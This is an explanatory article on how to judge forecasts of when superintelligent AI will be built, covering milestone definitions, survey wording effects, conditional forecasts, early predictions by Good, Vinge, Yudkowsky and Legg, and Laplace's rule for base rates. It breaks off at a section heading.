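# Forecasting when superintelligent AI will be built: what makes a date credible

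## What a dated forecast of superintelligence has to state

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to law and management. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lesser milestone, means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Writers disagree about how much work "most" covers and which humans the AI has to match, so a date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition. A timeline forecast states when AI will reach such a milestone, as a date, a range or a probability for each year. People have made these forecasts since the 1960s, and many of the predicted dates have passed without AI reaching the milestone.

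### Two stages and a feedback loop

Most current forecasters split the development of superintelligence into two stages. In the first, humans build AI that can do AI research. In the second, humans and AI together, or AI alone, build superintelligence. To forecast the first stage, a forecaster can look at what human researchers have achieved with growing budgets and faster chips. There is little history to go on for the second, which depends on how quickly research moves once software does most of it. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows this pattern. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario this way: AI first takes over all coding, and progress from there to superintelligence takes up the year 2027.

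A feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, drives the second stage. AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research further. Suppose human researchers need two years for some improvement, and the improved AI doubles the speed of research. The next improvement of equal difficulty takes one year and, after another doubling, the one after that takes six months. The three improvements take three and a half years instead of six. The loop weakens if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if researchers have to wait for something that AI cannot speed up. For example, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has actually improved a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

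Experts disagree widely about how strong the loop will be. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research project AI Impacts asked 299 AI researchers about a version of the argument: once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it 40% likely or less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the frontier companies. Both studies predate the strongest evidence. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding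 up AI progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate.

A forecast of superintelligence needs both a date for human-level AI and an estimate of the second stage, the time from there to superintelligence. AI Impacts asked another 282 researchers to assume that human-level AI exists and estimate the chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. Someone who gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2047 and accepts the 60% figure should give superintelligence at least a 30% chance by 2077 (0.5 × 0.6). The full probability is higher because it includes cases where human-level AI arrives after 2047 and superintelligence still follows by 2077. Someone who expects a strong feedback loop would put the two events a year or two apart.

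### A date, a range or a distribution

A single year is the simplest forecast but the hardest to interpret, because "2031" could mean the most likely year, the year by which the event is as likely as not, or a year by which the forecaster is almost sure it will have happened. A range is also ambiguous unless it comes with a probability. For example, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, summarised one large survey of AI researchers as a forecast that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Those years are when the combined forecast reaches 20% and 80%, which leaves a 40% chance that the event falls outside the range.

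A forecast is much more informative with two dates, each with a probability, than with one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older poll of experts, reported a median estimate of an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. A full distribution gives a probability for every year. The one below is invented, but its lopsided shape is typical.

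| Period | Chance that superintelligence arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 16% | 24% |
| 2029 | 12% | 36% |
| 2030 | 9% | 45% |
| 2031 | 7% | 52% |
| 2032 | 5% | 57% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 73% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% (0.6% a year) | 85% |
| After 2060, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which superintelligence is 50% likely to have arrived, is 2031. They differ because the distribution is skewed, since superintelligence cannot arrive before today but obstacles can delay it for decades. If a forecaster published only the mode, readers would not learn that superintelligence has just a 24% chance of arriving by the end of that year. The median also moves later as time passes without superintelligence. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, 76% of the original probability remains, and half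 of that lies beyond 2034, so the median moves to 2035 even though the forecaster's assumptions have not changed.

Forecasters seldom use the average, and the table shows why. If the last 15% stands for the year 2100, the average date is 2043; if it stands for 2200, the average is 2058. Real answers are wilder. Researchers in the survey that Adamczewski reanalysed had to say in how many years there would be an even chance that machines could do every human occupation. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000, because a few people wrote down enormous numbers. (The median here is the middle person's answer. The median of one forecaster's distribution is a different quantity, and press reports often run the two together.)

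### The reasoning chain

A credible date rests on a reasoning chain, a series of steps from present evidence to the date, and a reader can check each step separately. For superintelligence, the chain has seven steps.

1. The event: what has to be true on the day the forecast comes true, and how anyone would know.
2. The base rate: how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. This supplies a starting probability, before any evidence about current AI.
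3. The resources required: how much computing power the event needs, and when a developer will have it. The usual unit is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms.
4. The measured trend: some ability that testers have measured repeatedly, extended to the level that the event demands.
5. The handover to AI researchers: how much AI speeds up the work of building AI, and how far this bends the trend.
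6. The combined uncertainty: every link from the second to the fifth has its own range of error, and the forecaster has to merge them into a probability for each year.
7. The observations that would count against the forecast: what should be visible by when, so that a reader can tell that the forecast is failing before its last date has passed.

A mistake in the third or fourth link shifts the date, but a vague first link is worse because no later observation can show whether the date was right.

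### Defining an event that someone can check

Current forecasts differ in which milestone they date, as the four definitions below show, and one forecast gives no definition. The AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), while the November update by Lifland and colleagues concentrates on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on October 8, 2026, gives "AGI 2027" as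 the last of its nine predictions for the coming year but does not define AGI.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Humans for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AC | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | The company's own engineers |
| SAR | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of humans working without AI | The best researchers in the world |
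| TED-AI | AI is at least as good as humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts |
| LEAP's AGI | A system on the market beats humans on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Professionals at the 90th percentile, as they performed in 2025 |
| "AGI 2027" | No definition | No definition |

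AC and SAR are defined by a choice that a company would make. This has an advantage over a test score, because a company's preference would take into account the many things engineers do that no benchmark covers. But hardly any company will face the choice, and outsiders cannot observe a preference that nobody acts on. The AC test is also weaker than it sounds because it compares two losses. A company could meet it while its engineers still did work that the AI could not, provided that the AI's share was worth more.

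Forecasters who use AC therefore need a measurable stand-in for it, and their choice affects the date they forecast. The AI Futures Project began with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR measures it on software tasks. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon that AC requires, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He estimated that the horizon doubles every four months. Growing from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady rate this revision alone brings AC forward by about six months, with the definition of AC unchanged. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They now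 prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers' work, which is closer to what the definition describes.

TED-AI has a wider scope and a less precise definition. It covers "virtually all" tasks without naming the exceptions. The wording also changed, from "at least as good as" top experts in April to "better than" top experts in November. The change matters little if AI goes from matching top experts to surpassing them in weeks, but it matters more if that takes years. In their April charts, Kokotajlo and colleagues use "AGI" to mean TED-AI, so their AGI is only a step below superintelligence.

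LEAP's definition is the most exact of the four. It specifies the share of tasks, the human standard, the year of that standard and the price. It also requires a system that customers can buy, so an AI that a company keeps for its own research would not count, however capable, though it could satisfy SAR. Because the condition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. The wording is not quite consistent, though. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes the event as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which sets a higher human standard and omits the price.

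To settle the matter, the institute asks whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This guarantees an answer, but the forecast is then about the panel's opinion rather than about AI, and the two are easy to confuse. In an earlier round, the institute asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a discussion forum post, pointed out the error. A member who is sure that about a quarter of colleagues will pick "rapid" may think a rapid outcome very unlikely. The institute corrected the wording, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

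LEAP's definition is less demanding than TED-AI, because it requires AI to match a 90th-percentile professional rather than a top expert and allows one task in ten to go undone. Yet the median date among LEAP's experts is 2050, while the AI Futures Project's dates for TED-AI fall around the end of this decade or sooner. The rules on price, sale and stubborn professions may explain some of that gap, but most of it has to come from different beliefs about the pace of progress. Readers can work this out only because both groups wrote down their definitions.

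No such comparison is possible for "AGI 2027", because it states no conditions. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), Lee (2026) observes that Benaich grades his own predictions every autumn. Lee also holds that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. If by late 2027 a company has an AI that satisfies AC but fails LEAP's test, a grader could mark "AGI 2027" right or wrong with equal justification.

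### How wording moves the answer

The clearest measurement of how wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports two questions about nearly the same event. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL).

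| Chance | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The even-odds dates for tasks and occupations lie 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over. Thinking through hard cases may have led respondents to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read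 "occupations", or imagined employers actually replacing their staff.

That last reading contradicts the question, which included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the whole field, describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If forecasting specialists read the question that way, some of the respondents probably did too.

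Even the question's format affects the forecast. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, and the second group within 34 years, by 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

Adamczewski found that the press and other writers had reported this survey's tasks figure, 2047, far more widely than its occupations figure. When he combined the two questions and took the median across respondents instead of the mean used in the original analysis, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. The same answers can yield 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which question an analyst picks and how the analyst combines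 the responses. All of these dates may also be too late, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in its title as "sooner than we thought", but gives no separate dates for tasks and occupations. The gap between those dates is therefore established for three surveys and unconfirmed for the fourth.

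### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many forecast dates are conditional. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, they added "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition was reasonable because the same post urges companies to pause or pace their work, and a forecast that allowed for companies following that advice would understate the danger of ignoring it. But the condition changes what the forecast means. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 20% likely. The overall chance is 0.8 × 60% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. Someone planning for what will actually happen needs this overall figure, but deciding whether to slow down requires comparing the 60% with the 10%.

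LEAP's dates depend on a different condition, that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. The median expert gives this an 80% chance, and the median date of 2050 applies only if it happens. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts put the 75% point at 2065 under the same condition, so linear interpolation between the two dates gives an unconditional 50% chance by around 2057. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. Still, quoting "AGI by 2050" without the condition makes the panel's forecast seem several years earlier than it is.

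A forecaster has to define the condition as well as the event. If governments impose a brief pause in 2027 and no SAR appears that year, the forecast has failed only if the pause was too small to be "substantial", and nobody can settle that unless the forecaster defined the word beforehand. The condition rules out only deliberate slowdowns, so the forecaster still has to allow for a chip shortage or a war, either of which could delay AI by years without anyone having chosen the delay.

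## The early dates around 2010 and 2020, and why they were doubted

The best-known early forecasts of superintelligence described the event and gave a year, but left out most of the reasoning connecting the two. Three came from Irving John Good, a British statistician, in 1965; Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, in 1993; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, around 2000. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed, while Vinge's range extends to 2030.

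### Good: within the twentieth century

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. This is close to the modern definition of superintelligence. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion", but this gives no reason to expect the first one in 1990 rather than 2090. He thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both before they could build it. He offered a theory of how the brain physically represents memory and meaning, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons work together as units. But to predict a year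 from brain science, a forecaster has to know how much understanding is missing and how quickly researchers are gaining it, which a theory of memory doesn't show.

The failure of Good's prediction is only weak evidence against his judgement, because "more probable than not" could mean 51%, and events with a 51% chance fail to happen almost half the time.

### Vinge: between 2005 and 2030

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. In the body, he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named calendar years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year claims for thirty years. Vinge called its arrival "the Singularity", a point beyond which existing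 models of the world stop working.

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge also described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, so Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence is almost the same as a forecast for hardware alone.

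Vinge recognised the gap. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He did not estimate the delay. If the software took ten years longer than the hardware, the range of 2002 to 2032 would become 2012 to 2042, and two-fifths of it would fall after 2030, the latest date that Vinge said would not surprise him.

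Unlike many forecasters of the time, Vinge described what failure would look like. If the Singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. This was a real test, but it covered only hardware, so it could not have shown that the software was late. In notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) observed that computing power was still on Moravec's schedule, and he kept both of his dates.

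The range now has four years left, which makes it a bolder forecast than it was in 1993. Vinge never put a number on "surprised", but suppose it means a 5% chance that the event comes before 2005 and a 5% chance that it comes after 2030 or never, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. At the end of 2026, about 14% of the original probability remains for 2027 to 2030, and 5% for later or never. Anyone who still accepts the forecast would now give those four years a chance of about 73% (13.8 ÷ 18.8).

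### Yudkowsky: a target and a prediction

Over a few years, Yudkowsky gave several dates for different purposes. The first, which he calculated in 1996, put the Singularity in 2021. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he based it on hardware extrapolation and a simple model of computers improving computer hardware. In a September 1999 email headed *Re: Singularity?*, he gave 2020 as the date by which other AI researchers would make real headway "if I'm not running things". He added that he would like to have it done by 2005.

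The year 2010 first appeared as a target. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed finishing his project by 2010, or preferably 2005, though he wrote that this was "not the most likely date". He thought he had to finish before more dangerous technologies arrived, above all nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) documents that he guessed nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and expected someone to use it to destroy humanity. Because the 2010 target came from a guess about nanotechnology, it is not evidence of how long the work would take.

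In 2001, Yudkowsky's best guess was that his own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He called this only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. Elsewhere he said he did not "project" a date but had a target of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting with $100 million a year.

He planned to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it surpassed people. In the 1999 plan, he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers around the world to write the core software. Companies would pay for improvements because the AI would help programmers find bugs. He thought the best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in game-playing and chip design, and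 that matching it would be enough for the first stages.

Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete after he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He now thought a private team might build the seed AI in three stages. Within about a year, the method had changed from a worldwide industry to a small team, but the expected date stayed near 2010. Two projects that different would be unlikely to take the same time, which suggests that the date was not based on an estimate of the work.

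Yudkowsky later explained how he had arrived at the range of 2005 to 2020. His real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and he had moved each end outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment, and have found that people usually stop adjusting too early. Someone who starts by asking what could delay the Singularity by thirty years is likely to end up with a much wider range.

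Yudkowsky has also disavowed his work from that period, and his website told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. Garfinkel still counts the 2001 date as a failed forecast, and sees in it a habit of overrating his own insights into AI. Among his evidence is Flare, a programming language that the institute announced in 2001 as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel concedes that he picked unflattering examples and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999. Defenders add that the prediction was openly a guess. Critics answer, correctly, that disavowing a forecast does not remove it from the record, but a wrong guess at 21 is poor evidence about his views decades later unless the reasoning is also the same.

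### How a range becomes a single year

Later accounts often reduce these forecasts to one year each. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, charted predictions of the Singularity in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. His chart lists 2005 for Yudkowsky, the earliest year in Yudkowsky's range, and 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability across the twenty-first century and beyond. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, also gives single years for three of the forecasts in this table. Shane Legg, in the last row, co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

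| Forecaster | The forecast | Year in the archive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More likely than not by the end of the twentieth century | No entry compared | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means within thirty years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2023 | Range open until 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | 2010 | Missed |
| Legg, 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 2018 | Open |

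The archive's entry for Yudkowsky is fair in substance, since the whole range has passed, but its quotation differs from the one in Garfinkel's post, its cited source. The entry for Vinge follows the abstract of his paper and omits the range he gave to clarify his forecast. The entry for Legg is wrong because it marks his forecast as incorrect when human-level AI did not arrive around 2018, although he had given it only a one in ten chance of arriving by then. A well-calibrated forecaster should see nine out of ten such dates pass without the event.

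### The sceptics' case

Quoting the forecasts fairly does not settle whether there was good reason to believe their dates when they were published. Sceptics at the time thought there was not, because faster hardware would not provide the necessary software and nobody could say which design to build. They also objected that the forecasters wanted superintelligent AI or meant to build it themselves, and that no result before the forecast date could have shown the date to be wrong.

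The hardware objection was aimed mainly at Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by about 2045. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2008) complained that Kurzweil saw exponential curves everywhere, from transistor density to the number of mobile phones, and expected them to continue almost unabated until they reached physical limits. Aaronson himself saw a few fragile successes that could easily stop. Kelly had objected in 2006 that an exponential curve has no special point at which it becomes infinite, so it cannot by itself date a singularity. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he meant something like the edge of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and that nothing has to become infinite there. This justifies the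 word "singularity", but a forecaster who wants to date it still has to show which level of computing power puts the world at that edge.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave the fullest version of the software argument in 2011, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of the mind, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially because each advance reveals further complexity. They called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that software improves quickly too. In his example, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a speedup of roughly 1,000 times, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000 times. He also argued that the brain's complexity is limited because its design has to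 fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes.

Kurzweil's first reply shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips on a problem mathematicians have already defined, but Allen and Greaves were worried about a problem nobody had defined. The genome argument has a similar weakness, because a short design can still take a very long time to find, and evolution needed billions of years to find this one.

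Some believers in the Singularity accepted the hardware objection. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, because that depended on research breakthroughs. By then he had abandoned the kind of calculation that had given him a date of 2021. He returned to the subject in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imaginary dialogue that begins with a challenge to Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI around 2010.

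Yet hardware turned out to matter more than Yudkowsky expected. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team with a few deep insights and very little computing power. Garfinkel points out that progress since has depended heavily on huge amounts of computing power and data. The sceptics were right that faster chips would not produce the software, but chips made it possible to train large neural networks, which learn much of what programmers had expected to write by hand.

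Aaronson doubted the early dates mainly because nobody had a design for human-level AI. He explained that researchers in his field often can state a problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to ask which easier question they would have to answer first. Nobody could answer many of the easier questions about human-level AI, so he thought an estimate of the total time was worth little. When pressed, he guessed that it would take many more centuries or millennia, but he allowed for surprises.

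Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was treating ignorance as if it were knowledge that AI was far away. Something always feels very hard to people who do not know how to do it. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible when they were a hundred years away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of few goals that people had reached by centuries of steady work and essentially none that had taken millennia.

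Both sides had a point. If nobody knows the design, a forecast of 2008 or 2010 is far too narrow, as Aaronson's argument implies. But the same ignorance rules out confidence in a distant date, and Aaronson doubted that the Singularity would come before 2300. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, Yudkowsky's latest year will have been wrong by twenty years and Aaronson's guess by centuries.

The objection about motives is easiest to document in Yudkowsky's case. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. An earlier definition had included people who only thought the Singularity would happen. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote that he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan. Kelly suspected that forecasters had a more personal hope, that a superhuman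 AI would let people copy their minds into computers and live for ever, and thought this drew them towards dates they might live to see.

A date can be right whatever the forecaster's motive. Yudkowsky's 2010 target came at least as much from fear of nanotechnology as from hope, and Legg was also trying to build the AI whose arrival he forecast. But people who plan to build something have trouble forecasting when it will be done, because the date depends on whether they get funding. Yudkowsky made his 2001 prediction conditional on funding but didn't say how much, so supporters could always blame a missed date on lack of money and no critic could prove them wrong.

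The complaint about intermediate results applies best to Good's forecast. Vinge offered hardware progress as a test, and Yudkowsky's plan included a sequence of technologies, from the Flare language to a program that could improve its own compiler (the software that turns a programmer's text into instructions for a machine). But these were stages of his own project. If Flare came late, readers could conclude that the institute was behind schedule, but could infer little about when anyone else might build superintelligence. The milestones also became obsolete when the plan did.

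### Legg's distribution

Legg's forecast did better on most of these points, although it concerned human-level AI rather than superintelligence. In December 2009 he predicted human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036. By his own account, he had expected it at about the same time since 1999. Al Fin (2009) quoted and criticised the forecast in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*.

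Legg predicted that computers capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would be commonplace by 2020, so computing power would probably stop being the obstacle and the main question would be whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He argued that the brain looks like a sensible design for an AGI, with a system for reinforcement learning (learning from reward) and layers of perception and action that represent the world at different levels of detail. The hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would develop models powerful enough to do its job. His several candidates included deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network.

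Al Fin, a pseudonymous blogger, expected most predictions for 2020 or 2025 to fail. He argued that human intelligence does not run on algorithms, that the cortex is often chaotic, and that nobody knew which other parts of the brain an AI would have to copy. The predictions for 2020 did fail, but his reasoning now looks weak. Deep belief networks fell out of use, and researchers got much further with other large neural networks without settling how the cortex works. Legg was therefore right about the general approach, though he picked the wrong candidates.

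At the end of 2011 Legg left his prediction unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time has a long tail of late dates. Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years away and the mean 17, which implies a median of about 16 years, or 2027, and a 90% chance by about 2036. But when an interviewer asked Legg the same year for his 10%, 50% and 90% dates, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. His median was about a year later than the distribution implies, and his 90% date about 14 years later. He seems to have been much less sure of the tail of his distribution than of the middle.

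He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019, which gave readers an earlier date to check. This system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple problems, including new ones. By 2019 AI could do each of these things at a basic level, but in separate systems. DeepMind's Gato, which combined most of them, appeared in 2022, so this part of the forecast came true two or three years late. Delaying the whole forecast in proportion would move the median from 2028 to the early 2030s, although the rapid progress since 2022 is a reason not to apply this adjustment mechanically.

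The weakest part of Legg's forecast is its definition of the event. In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term. He has since separated minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave minimal AGI an even chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. His median date is unchanged, but it now applies only to the easier milestone. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and full AGI in 2033, it will be unclear which of them should count for the 2011 forecast.

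Legg's forecast also gave no date for superintelligence. He thought the people who built a human-level AI would probably be the ones to scale it up, and that it might then improve itself. He said this could happen very fast or prove impossible, and that nobody knew which.

### What a missed date refutes

Suppose that in 2000 someone gave 40% probability to the view that superintelligence was coming soon, 40% to its coming after 2020, and 20% to its never coming. The "soon" view implied a 90% chance by 2020. When 2020 passes without superintelligence, the probability of the "soon" view falls to a tenth of what it was, before rescaling. Rescaling the three probabilities to total 100% gives about 6%, 63% and 31%.

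The missed date makes both "never" and "later" more likely, and "later" is still twice as likely as "never". Under both views there would be no superintelligence by 2020, so the missed date doesn't favor one over the other. Anyone who concludes from Yudkowsky's failed date that superintelligence is impossible needs another argument, such as Al Fin's claim about the nature of intelligence.

The reasoning behind the date has held up much worse. If a forecaster expected superintelligence within a few years of hardware matching the brain, and the hardware arrived without it, the forecaster has to fix that step before using the argument again. Many did not. *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a web page whose compiler had guessed in about 1998 that the technology would be ready between late 2010 and late 2014, notes that people tend to move their predictions later as time passes. Moving the year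 is reasonable if something else in the argument has changed, such as the estimate of how long the software will take, but otherwise the new date is no more credible than the old one.

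## Starting from base rates

The sceptics of the early dates mostly argued about particulars, such as the missing software and the forecasters' motives. A forecaster can also start by asking how often similar projects succeed and how long they take, which psychologists call the outside view. The inside view means reasoning from the details of the case, such as the team, its plan and its funding.

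In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates the difference with a school textbook he and several colleagues began in the 1970s. After a year of work, each of them privately estimated how long the draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate close to everyone else's, and the book took another eight years.

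Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke. He argues more generally that a plan covers the steps people can foresee, while long delays come from events they can't, such as illness, divorce and trouble with officials. The record of similar projects includes such delays, so he recommends starting there and adjusting for whatever is special about the case. The order matters because people anchor on their starting point, as Yudkowsky did with his range. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes overly optimistic forecasts in general to the inside view. Collins's *The outside view* cites a 2012 study of private equity investments in which the outside view did better.

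### Laplace's rule for a run of failures

Nobody has built superintelligence, so a base rate for it has to come from failures alone. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. The rule assumes that success has the same unknown chance, p, every year, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first year.

1. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.
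2. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).
4. After n failures, the chance that the next m years also fail is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
5. The chance of at least one success in those m years is the remainder, m/(n + m + 1).

The usual starting point is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. By 2001 there had been 45 years without success, and nine remained until 2010. The rule gives 9/55, or about 16%, for success by 2010. For 2020, the end of Yudkowsky's range, it gives 19/65, or 29%. In 2026, after 70 years, it gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years.

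These figures apply equally to AGI, superintelligence and anything else that researchers have sought since 1956 without success. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, so its probability should be lower, but the formula doesn't account for difficulty.

### Why 16% was too generous

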